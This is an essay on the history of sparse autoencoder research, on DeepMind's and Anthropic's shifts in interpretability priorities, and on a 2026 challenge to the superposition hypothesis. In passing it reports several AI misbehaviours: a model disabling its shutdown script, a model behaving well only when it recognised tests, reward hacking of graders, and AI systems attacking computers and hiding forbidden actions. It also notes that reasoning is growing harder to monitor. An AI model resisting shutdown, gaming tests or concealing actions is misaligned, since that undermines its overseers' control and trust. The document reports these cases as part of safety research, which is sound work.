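| Farrell and colleagues | October 2024 | Conmy is an author | Gemma and Gemma 2 |
| Wu and colleagues | January 2025 | Nanda advised on choosing latents | Gemma 2 |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | February 2025 | Nanda and Rajamanoharan are authors | Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 |
| Smith and colleagues | March 2025 | The team itself | Gemma 2 |

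All four studies used Gemma Scope for at least some of their experiments, so a weakness specific to those autoencoders could have affected all of them. The main probing results were repeated on a Llama model, which reduces this concern somewhat. *AxBench* comes closest to an independent assessment, although Atticus Geiger co-wrote both it and the earlier negative result on geographic facts.

On the other hand, these negative results deserve more weight than the same results from a rival would, because the people who produced them had little reason to want them. Nanda and Rajamanoharan had spent much of the previous year on autoencoders, and Kantamneni and colleagues report that some of their own early findings favoured the method until they tried better baselines.

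Continuing the earlier count of public evidence on usefulness gives a rough idea of the size of the shock. If each study is a signal with 70 percent accuracy, the odds that autoencoders are useful stood at about 5.4 to 1, including the unlearning result. DeepMind's own experiment would have reduced the odds to 2.33 to 1, which still favours the method and fits the team's view that its result wasn't enough by itself. Adding the steering and probing studies brings the odds to 0.43 to 1, or a 30 percent chance that the method is useful.

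The chance depends a lot on how we count the evidence. If we treat the two probing studies as one signal, because they share authors, autoencoders and a question, the chance is 50 percent. If we treat them as separate but drop the Anthropic result that Kantamneni and colleagues called into question, it is about 16 percent. An accuracy of 70 percent is surely too low for a study of 113 datasets. If we use 90 percent for that study and the original starting odds, the chance falls to 10 percent.

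On one reading of these figures, a modest amount of new information overturned a weakly supported consensus, much as the 1992 model predicts. Three leading companies had published papers for a year, but with so little evidence of practical usefulness that three more studies could reverse the balance. If the field had run broad comparisons from the start and autoencoders had performed best in most of them, the same three studies would hardly have mattered.

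The other reading is that evidence accumulated and people followed it. The new results covered two different practical uses, probing and steering, and one of the probing studies was by far the broadest test of its kind. Together they are much more than one person's private signal. They also weren't a complete surprise, since Nanda (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders*, a talk at a major machine-learning conference, had set out to assess the evidence for the method and its biggest problems.

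The second reading fits the size of the shock better. The news had such an effect because the earlier evidence was thin, but a cascade also requires people to set aside what they know themselves.

The odds don't fully explain the decision, though. In the earlier example, where success was worth ten times what it takes to try the method, any chance above 10 percent justified trying it, and nearly all of these estimates are higher than that. The team must also have come to think that success would be worth less or that its time was better spent elsewhere. Smith and colleagues suggest both. They had stopped expecting autoencoders to transform interpretability and were surprised by how well linear probes worked. The retreat therefore looks partly like a move to a better substitute, although probes are much older than the autoencoders they beat and can only look for concepts that somebody has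 already thought of.

### Who was following whom?

The DeepMind team's decision doesn't fit the definition of a cascade. Its members had been running their own experiments on autoencoders for at least a year, had published the disappointing ones along with the rest, and changed course after running more. One could argue that the team was too slow to compare autoencoders with linear probes, and that other groups' enthusiasm had made the comparison seem less urgent. That would be a milder form of influence, in which the crowd affects which experiments people run but not whether they believe the results.

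Outsiders' reactions are harder to judge, because they may depend on whether people read the post, which gave the reasons for the decision, the data and a long list of caveats. People who heard only that DeepMind had given up on autoencoders knew what a well-informed group had chosen and little else, and cascades form under those conditions.

The announcement drew more attention than the team's first update. It has 117 points on the forum's list of the team's posts, Google DeepMind's *GDM Interp Progress Updates*, compared with 73 and 80 for the two parts of that update, and the forum's moderators selected it as recommended reading. Readers also seem to have dropped some of its caveats as the news spread. The blogger agarriga, in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, calls the post the apparent turning point and describes the team as stopping work on autoencoders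 and starting work on probes instead, which is simpler and more drastic than what the team had announced. According to agarriga, people now say that autoencoders don't work and imply that one should work on something else.

If those people had read the studies, they were learning from evidence, even if they exaggerated it. Otherwise, they may have joined a new cascade in the opposite direction. In the running example, where the social belief in a popular method is 75 percent, a newcomer who treated the announcement as 90 percent reliable would abandon the method even after a favourable first-hand impression. A newcomer who treated it as 80 percent reliable would still follow their own impression. Counting the four studies as independent when they partly overlap would push people towards leaving, just as counting every follower as an independent signal had pushed them towards joining.

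Some newcomers also had practical reasons to follow the team. Nanda takes on about eight trainees every six months through the mentoring programme MATS, and agarriga attributes much of the initial popularity of autoencoders to Nanda's charisma and many young mentees. MATS trainees led the probing and unlearning studies, so they had evidence of their own. Later trainees would have had good reason to choose a topic that Nanda still wanted to supervise, whatever they thought of autoencoders.

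Nobody appears to have asked the researchers who left autoencoder research what they had read or tried first. The one outsider who has described the change in detail, agarriga, went against the crowd both times, staying out of the field during the excitement of 2024 and now considering the rush away from it an overcorrection. The method did not help agarriga's work on other kinds of network.

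## What happened to sparse autoencoder research after March 2025

If the rush away from sparse autoencoders was as complete as agarriga suggests, researchers' later work should show it. But they could have given up improving the method, using it as a tool, or believing that it would one day make models fully readable. In March 2025, DeepMind's team stopped most of its work on improving the method but kept using it as a tool. A count of papers would not distinguish between these three kinds of retreat.

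### Did researchers leave?

The evidence on how many researchers kept working on sparse autoencoders is indirect. In September 2025, the podcaster Robert Wiblin wrote in his introduction to an interview with Nanda that mechanistic interpretability had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. That figure covers the whole field, so it doesn't show whether many of them had switched from autoencoders to other topics within it.

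On 1 December 2025, Nanda, Smith and six colleagues on DeepMind's team published a statement of strategy, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They were still excited about using autoencoders to look for signs of scheming in a model, but warned that this work was "not very neglected". So nine months after the announcement, the team still thought plenty of people were working on at least one use of autoencoders. They thought it was much easier to make a large contribution to the study of models that reason step by step, because researchers had explored it less.

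Papers kept appearing too. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) cites ten works dated 2025 that report faults in the method, including the probing and steering comparisons and DeepMind's own results. It also cites at least two new autoencoder designs from that year, one of them Korznikov's. Critical papers count towards the total, so the number of papers about autoencoders could rise while confidence in them fell. Papers also appear months after researchers choose their topics, and some of those dated 2025 came out before DeepMind's announcement.

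It is harder to document researchers leaving a topic than to document papers. One commenter thanked Nanda for the December statement and added that "Most people pivot quietly." If so, a count of announcements will miss most of the people who left. The commenter, who had doubted mechanistic interpretability for years, blamed the long dominance of one approach partly on a culture of "genius worship". That would be herding behind leaders, but the commenter never followed them and so is not a good source on why others did.

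This evidence makes a total collapse by the end of 2025 very unlikely, but it can't show whether the number of people working on autoencoders fell by half, by a tenth or not at all.

### DeepMind's second retreat

The December statement went further than the March announcement. The team had stopped aiming for near-complete reverse-engineering, which means working out nearly everything a network does and how. They now wanted to choose problems that matter for the safety of future AI and measure their progress on "proxy tasks", objective tests they could run on current models.

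They also wanted to try the simplest methods first, even if these didn't involve looking inside the model. In one experiment, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning and suspected that the model was confused because it couldn't both finish its task and allow the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

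The team gave two broad reasons for the change. AI had advanced quickly, which created new problems to study, and ambitious goals like reverse-engineering still seemed far out of reach. They thought the strongest argument was that the new approach seemed likely to do more good, so disappointing results were only part of the case.

In the statement, the team also reviewed their work on autoencoders, which had taken up much of 2024. They had judged new designs by how accurate their reconstructions were, and now considered this a serious tactical mistake. A perfect reconstruction would have been wonderful, but nobody knew whether a somewhat smaller error made any practical difference. The team had hoped that autoencoders would give a readable account of any activity in a model, but felt that in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* they had learned little about whether this was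 possible.

This is the most direct testimony that the boom produced many results but little information about what mattered. But it comes from people who had already changed their minds, and they may underestimate how much they thought they knew at the time.

A case from Anthropic had added to their doubts. Anthropic's alignment tests found no misbehaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the model had become much better at recognizing tests and behaving well in them. When researchers at Anthropic subtracted a direction in the model's activity that corresponded to awareness of being tested, the model misbehaved about 8 percent of the time. Autoencoders were no better than ordinary steering at suppressing this awareness, although the DeepMind team said they would certainly have predicted in 2024 that autoencoders would make such a task easier. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a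 talk given the day after the statement appeared, Nanda described the case as influential.

The team still recommended autoencoders for finding things nobody had thought to look for. Researchers had used them to discover that a model represents whether it can recall facts about a given person or place, and to uncover a goal that other researchers had deliberately hidden in a model. When the question was clear from the start, the team thought it better to build a dataset and study that. They mentioned one exception, a study in which autoencoders seemed to help classifiers detect personal information, although other methods did better on purely English data.

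### Autoencoders with random parts

In February 2026, Korznikov and colleagues asked the more basic question of whether autoencoders find the right concepts at all. Like Conjecture in 2022, they made artificial activity from a known list of directions. They used 3,200 directions in a space of 100 dimensions. This ratio of 32, compared with Conjecture's two, is closer to the proportions researchers use on real models. About 20 directions were active at a time, and the researchers gave each autoencoder the right number of latents and the right number to activate.

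When every direction was equally common, three of the four designs recovered almost none of them, though they captured about 67 percent of the variation in the activity. One of the three closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 directions. The fourth design, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest latents on each input, recovered 99.9 percent, so recovery was possible.

In the more realistic version, some directions appeared in about 1 in 16 inputs and others in about 1 in 300,000. All four designs now captured about 71 percent of the variation. TopK recovered 43 percent of the directions, while the other three designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent, almost all of them common ones.

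An autoencoder can miss most of the directions and still reconstruct the activity fairly well, because common directions account for most of it. With the frequencies Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 9 percent of directions make up about 59 percent of all appearances, and the most common 43 percent make up nearly 99 percent. The rare directions an autoencoder misses can still matter for safety research, since a model might plan to deceive someone only once in a hundred thousand conversations.

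Real models come with no list of correct answers, so the second test compared ordinary autoencoders with versions that had some weights fixed at random values. The researchers trained both kinds on two open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. One version had random decoder directions, so training could not change what each latent contributed. Another had a random encoder, so chance largely determined what activated each latent. In a "soft-frozen" version, the decoder directions could move only a limited distance from their random starting points. If the usual scores measure whether an autoencoder has learned real concepts, the fully trained autoencoders should score much higher than the others.

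| Test | Random baselines | Full training |
|---|---|---|
| Variation reconstructed | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated readability score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts with a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The soft-frozen version, which came close to full training on the first two tests, is less random than it sounds, because its directions had a lot of room to learn. They had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, a direction that starts at a right angle to some concept can still turn until its similarity to that concept is 0.6.

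Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good standard scores don't prove that an autoencoder has found meaningful concepts, but they don't claim that it has found none. Their conclusion still weakens much of the evidence from 2023 and 2024, when researchers relied heavily on reconstruction and readability. The earlier finding that autoencoders trained on random networks get similar readability scores also supports their conclusion. They offer their baselines as a check for future designs, so they evidently expected people to keep developing autoencoders.

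### Replacing latents with sentences

Three months later, Anthropic researchers introduced a method with the same aim as sparse autoencoders but without any latents. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) compress a model's activity into a few paragraphs of English. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, receives the activity $h$ at one point in a text and writes a description $z$. A shortened second copy, the reconstructor $R$, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activity. Training both copies minimizes the average of

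$$\|h - R(z)\|^2$$

which is the reconstruction error from the sparse autoencoder's loss. Here the sentences do the job of the few active latents, and nobody has to label them afterwards.

As with sparse autoencoders, a low error doesn't guarantee that the result means what it seems to mean. Gibberish would also produce a low error if the reconstructor could decode it, and some early runs did produce garbled text while their reconstructions improved. The researchers now train both copies on ordinary summaries of text first, and penalize the verbalizer for straying too far from readable language. Training on the summaries alone yields reconstructions that capture 30 to 40 percent of the variation in the activity, and further training raises this to between 60 and 80 percent.

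The method helped Anthropic check Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, the method's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and even before the word "vodka" appeared in the message. The researchers suspected faulty training examples, and found some in which the request had been translated into English but the answer was still in the original language.

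The descriptions also contain many false details. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a source that the passage didn't mention. General themes are more reliable than specifics, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring words. Researchers still need some other way to check the descriptions.

In another test of Opus 4.6, the researchers gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculator to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that. The researchers then traced how sparse autoencoder latents influenced the reply, and found that one for numbers ending in 91 was already active while the model was reading the problem. They also compared descriptions with active latents more generally, and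 usually found that the two agreed.

Sparse autoencoders were less useful for investigating models. In 2025, Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it, with autoencoders among the available tools. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later gave an AI agent a similar task, using a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit supposed flaws in the system that graded its answers, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes. Agents with the new method could find the underlying cause without seeing the training data. Giving them a sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help in any version of the test. The autoencoder had a latent for chocolate in recipes, but apparently none for the idea that linked all the model's odd behaviors.

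The comparison somewhat favours the new method because the verbalizer started as a copy of the model under investigation and so inherited some knowledge of the planted documents that described the flaws, whereas the autoencoder learned only from general text. In earlier work, agents had succeeded with an autoencoder whose training data included those documents. But an investigator who already had the documents would have little need for an autoencoder.

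Subhash Kantamneni, one of the paper's three joint first authors, had also led the 2025 study in which latents failed to improve probes. The last author, Samuel Marks, had argued that DeepMind's experiment didn't really test autoencoders. They had drawn different lessons from the 2025 results but were now working on the same possible replacement for sparse autoencoders.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

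On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had changed direction over the past year. The team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into readable components and describing how these work together. It now puts more effort into research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and it also studies models' thinking at other levels of abstraction.

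Lindsey begins by saying that safety researchers today need to explain bad behaviour, catch it during training and use, and predict how training will affect later models.

The next reason is that monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning may become less reliable. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Tools that inspect a model's internal activity directly would matter more if this trend continued.

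Lindsey also points to real incidents in which Claude and other AI systems have attacked people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" at the time, and Lindsey's team has spent a lot of effort on such cases.

All three reasons are about urgent work, and they would apply even if sparse autoencoders had met every expectation. The team also had negative results by then, including the audits in which autoencoders failed to help, but a topic can shrink without such results when researchers have a new and urgent use for their time.

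The team's smaller publications suggest the change was gradual. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) for May includes a study of how to predict which features will steer a model's behaviour. The only new item in the October issue, by Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), describes the J++ lens, which reads concepts from a model's middle layers. It improves on a method that averages a huge number of Jacobians, tables of how much each output of a calculation changes when its inputs change slightly, by learning to discard the groups of measurements that give poor readings. The result is one fixed table for each layer, with no dictionary of latents.

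DeepMind's and Anthropic's decisions weren't independent, so an outsider shouldn't count them as two separate signals. The DeepMind team took their leading example, the model that recognized tests, from Lindsey's team, and thanked Lindsey and Marks for comments on the December 2025 statement. Lindsey had also explained to them how the two teams differ, in that Lindsey's team tends to explore a puzzling behaviour freely and use an objective task only to confirm what it finds.

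### Those who still want full understanding

Some critics thought DeepMind's team had given up too soon. One commenter on the team's December 2025 statement argued that scientists often make major discoveries out of curiosity, without knowing beforehand what the discoveries will be good for. Another replied that most progress comes from modest steps. In the statement, the team conceded that undirected research may produce the most important insights and that some of the field should pursue it, but thought that researchers' own tastes already drew too many of them to it.

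*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post, argues that looking inside a model takes extra effort and the results have to compete with simpler methods on practical tasks. The work that survives is then whatever scores well, whether or not anyone understands the model better. The post also criticizes natural language autoencoders because nobody can trace which part of the model's activity led to a particular sentence, and because the sentence may be invented. Invented sentences are a real problem, but Anthropic's researchers cross-check important claims. The lack of traceability is more serious for anyone who wants to know how a model works. Each latent in a sparse autoencoder contributes a known direction to the reconstruction, whereas the verbalizer that writes the sentences is itself a large network that nobody fully understands.

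Other defenders of the ambitious programme no longer think it needs autoencoders. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers can read a network's own neurons, and a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), supports this. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports mixed but fairly encouraging results from using neurons in place of trained tools in safety work. OpenAI's chief executive also took a particular interest in Cammarata's work while OpenAI was discussing acquiring or partnering with Cammarata's employer, Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

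### Decline or change of use?

Researchers at Anthropic were still using sparse autoencoders to check other tools in 2026, a year after DeepMind's announcement, and Korznikov and colleagues were still working out how to evaluate new ones. This wasn't a reversal, because researchers didn't all turn against sparse autoencoders.

Dissolution fits a little better, because researchers went in several directions and often had their own evidence. Some turned to steering or natural language autoencoders, and others to single neurons or the model's written reasoning. But a single public signal can dissolve a cascade in the 1992 model, whereas the important evidence here arrived over almost two years, and each new result gave researchers another reason to change direction.

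The shift at DeepMind and Anthropic is best described as a change in how they used sparse autoencoders. In 2024, sparse autoencoders were the main route to understanding a whole model, and improving them was a goal in itself. By 2026, they were one tool among several, most useful for exploring a model without a clear question in mind or for checking another method's answer. Work on the method probably declined at both labs, by an explicit decision at DeepMind and more gradually at Anthropic.

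A slow decline in the rest of the field is plausible but unproven. The best evidence would be a quarterly count, starting in 2023, of newcomers who chose autoencoders for their first project, because they had the least invested in the method and could change direction most easily. A sharp fall in the spring of 2025 would suggest that they were responding to the announcement, while a gradual fall through 2026 would suggest that they were responding to the accumulating evidence and the new alternatives.

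## The 2026 challenge to the superposition hypothesis

Researchers built sparse autoencoders because they thought neural networks spread unrelated concepts over shared neurons. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its main evidence for this. Cammarata had helped find the most famous piece of that evidence and had believed in it himself. By early December the argument was less than two months old, so we can write down what a cascade would look like before anyone knows the outcome.

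### A car among the dogs

In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found that a car feature in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons in the next layer. They concluded that the network was short of neurons and had stored the car feature as a combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. They and four colleagues published the circuit in 2020 in *Zoom In*, which introduced superposition to the field.

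Cammarata now thinks the network was combining features in the ordinary way, because no later neuron reads the combination. This is a good objection, since a network gains nothing by storing a concept it can't retrieve. He also writes that this circuit was "the only one we showed, and the only one I ever saw", and he knows of no other published example.

Another well-known neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now says it detects a V shape common to both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

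### Neurons that grow offshoots

Cammarata proposes instead that a neuron starts with one job and takes on related ones as the network trains, a process he calls recursive generalization. One neuron at first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think the network had combined unrelated things, as the superposition hypothesis holds. If Cammarata is right, researchers can trace how those things are related and study the neurons directly, instead of training a second network to untangle them.

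The two accounts differ about small networks. If a shortage of neurons forces unrelated concepts to share a neuron, smaller networks should have more of these mixed neurons. Cammarata trained improved versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that the small ones instead had neurons for broader concepts, such as one for cars where a larger network had several for different kinds of car. This seems better evidence for his account than his headline percentages, which depend more on judgement.

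In the last layer of the original InceptionV1, almost no neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata finds that 99 to 100 percent are easy to interpret when the network has the same size and training data but uses later design improvements. A network of this size can evidently learn interpretable neurons. It is less clear why the original was so hard to interpret, since the improvements might have removed real superposition. To address this, Cammarata also retrained the original design and followed the least interpretable neurons he could find. He found that they had come to respond to neighbouring concepts.

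Cammarata's main figure for language models comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model. A neuron's activity can be positive or negative, and he counts each sign, or "pole", separately. He estimates that roughly 90 percent of poles have one main function, often with small related offshoots. About 7 percent have two related functions, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 percent. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

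Both models and tools have improved since then, but the two figures aren't really comparable because so much of the difference may come from definitions. Cammarata says the 90 percent depends on how much weak activity one counts and what one considers a single job. When the "Titanic" neuron is weakly active, for example, the text may be about other voyages or steam engines. He included a number mainly because early readers felt lost without one.

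He also rechecked neurons that seemed to have unrelated functions, and says the fault was almost always in the tool. For instance, it had missed that the Titanic neuron often predicts the word "boat". These corrections may all be right, but rechecking only the apparent failures biases the score upward. Blind ratings, like those Anthropic used for latents in 2023, would be more convincing.

### Goodfire's three tests

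In November, Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, published a more systematic study of a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each word or word fragment through only a few of its many groups of neurons.

The first test measured how many neurons matter at any moment. Switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in the expert groups increased the model's prediction loss by only 2.9 percent.

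The second tested whether a neuron's work can be described briefly. The researchers traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped similar cases. Most neurons had either a single role or one that mattered far more than the others. This is a different question from whether all the texts that activate a neuron look alike.

In the third test, AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons, and another model used them to predict the neurons' behaviour. That model could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. When the researchers switched a neuron off, activity simulated from its description repaired 73 percent of the damage they thought repairable. The descriptions also helped produce texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion words and word fragments.

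Random text is an easy baseline, though. A description as loose as "American places" would help distinguish passages about Colorado from random ones, even if the neuron responded only to Colorado. The simulation is a harder test, but it covers only strong activity. Tigges and colleagues find that neurons have most of their effect in roughly the top and bottom 3 percent of their range. They also accept that some neurons do have unrelated functions.

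The paper also includes comparisons with random directions in the model's activity, which should help show whether neurons are special. Such checks matter because *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that many methods, even causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of untrained networks. The title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon.

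### Doubts and further tests

The essay delighted some readers, one of whom called it a major moment in scientific history, but specialists were less enthusiastic. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford thought it little more than a hunch, and that Nanda found it interesting but not a significant change to the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of leading models. His objection doesn't contradict Cammarata's percentages, since someone could label every neuron without knowing how the neurons work together to produce an answer. Cammarata agrees that some people have taken his claims too far and that the importance of combinations of neurons is an open question.

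*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by a group that posts as inneratom-ai (2026), extended Goodfire's first test to 23 open models. The group measured how many neurons each model needed per word or word fragment to keep the rise in loss to 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. A model's whole calculation could therefore become harder to follow as models grow, even if each neuron is readable.

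The group also found that Goodfire's model looked less sparse when they included the "shared expert", a group of neurons that is always active. Goodfire's rule then kept about 18 percent of active neurons instead of 7.8 percent. Ranking all the neurons together lowered the share needed to 12 percent. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the routing, which sorts the text before it reaches them. The group hasn't yet checked this in Goodfire's model and warns that the result may differ there.

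testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks what texts Goodfire used and whether the descriptions would still work on gibberish, newly invented patterns or attempts to get past a model's safety training. The question is important because safety researchers most need explanations when a model behaves in unfamiliar ways.

Support has also come from outside Goodfire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a project in Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. It adds the word "John" in both cases, which explains an activation pattern that otherwise looks like superposition. In the cases they sampled, neurons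 added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

In their second study, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods. Sparse autoencoders had performed poorly in similar comparisons, and using neurons requires no extra training.

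### One signal or many?

The belief in superposition also rested on evidence beyond the car circuit. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Anthropic (2022) trained tiny networks to store five features in two dimensions. A network kept only the two most important features when all five were common, but stored all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon, when they were rare. The experiment shows that training can produce superposition without anyone designing it in, but not how much superposition a large language model contains.

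Researchers had also observed many neurons that they couldn't read, including some in the 2023 study by Bricken and colleagues. These observations fit superposition, but also poor tools or neurons with offshoots. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher would find unreadable neurons 90 percent of the time if superposition were the cause and 80 percent of the time if it were not. Ten independent findings would then multiply the odds of superposition by only about 3.2, while two private signals of 70 percent accuracy would multiply them by about 5.4.

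Sparse autoencoders find more readable latents than there are neurons, which looks like further support for superposition, but a large autoencoder might also give separate latents to the related offshoots of a single neuron. There was plenty of evidence, but little of it could distinguish superposition from its rivals, and later writers could easily mistake its quantity for strength. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues wrote in *From superposition to sparse codes* (March 2025) that recent evidence suggested that networks store features in superposition.

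Part of the hypothesis may be true even if Cammarata is right about neurons. In a language model, layers of neurons read from and add to a shared list of numbers called the residual stream, which is usually shorter than the list of neurons in a layer. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the stream, where the need to save space is much greater. Linsefors thinks superposition among neurons would cause too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably not be worth the trouble. Many sparse autoencoders were trained on the residual stream, so they could still be useful even if neurons are readable.

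Anthropic researchers were still using the hypothesis shortly before the essay appeared. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer model to study feature connections that are useless or harmful to its behaviour. They attribute these connections to the narrowness of the residual stream. In their view, researchers with a perfect list of features would still have to sort out false connections, even if individual neurons were readable.

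*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) separately challenges an assumption behind much of this work, that a concept corresponds to a direction in a model's activity. Hewitt trained one direction that steered a model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Two other directions each steered the model towards one task, but adding them together steered it towards a third, unrelated task. These experiments show that directions can fail to behave like concepts in ordinary language models, which is a difficulty for both sparse autoencoders and simple accounts of superposition. They don't show how often such directions occur naturally, because Hewitt searched for directions with these effects.

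### What Goodfire stands to gain

Goodfire has a commercial interest in the idea that people can understand AI models, and the talks with OpenAI that The Information reported may have increased that interest. This is a reason to want outside tests, especially of figures that depend on judgement.

But the company hasn't always had an interest in favouring neurons. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* introduced a demonstration product based on the older method, though the company had retired the product by February 2026. In a post about studying a trillion-parameter model, Goodfire called sparse autoencoders "a core tool of interpretability". Cammarata was also reinterpreting his own best-known result, which people seldom do for convenience. He has put the retrained vision model online for anyone to browse, and Goodfire has released an atlas of the language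 model's neurons, so outsiders can judge for themselves without repeating months of work.

### What should happen next

If belief in superposition was a cascade, most researchers accepted it because others had, and a public change of mind by one of its originators should be enough to make them consult their own evidence. Many should reconsider within months, including people who have tested nothing, and some should start to share old notes about readable neurons. Researchers' choices should then become more varied, although a new herd could soon form around neurons on little more evidence than the old one had.

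If researchers believed in superposition because of strong evidence, the essay alone should change their views only a little. Independent tests should change them more, but only as far as the results justify. Researchers might, for example, give up superposition among neurons but keep it for the residual stream. Goodfire's free atlas makes it harder to tell whether the belief rested on evidence or on a cascade, because it gives newcomers a practical reason to choose neurons in either case.

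The specialists' early responses look more like the second case, since several reserved judgement and others ran experiments. Some researchers had kept studying neurons throughout the boom in sparse autoencoders. As inneratom-ai note, a group at Transluce had shown in November 2025 that circuits built from neurons could be sparse and faithful to the model.

Cammarata's history contains one hint of a cascade. He writes that recursive generalization first appeared in a forgotten subsection of a 2021 paper he had worked on, so he kept believing in superposition after seeing something that pointed away from it. But he hadn't yet watched neurons grow during training, and the observation may have been too weak to change a reasonable person's mind.

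The next test may be a labelling study of the 90 percent claim, which inneratom-ai plans to run. If the study finds far fewer neurons with one main function than claimed, and newcomers still keep switching to research on neurons, the evidence will not explain their switching.
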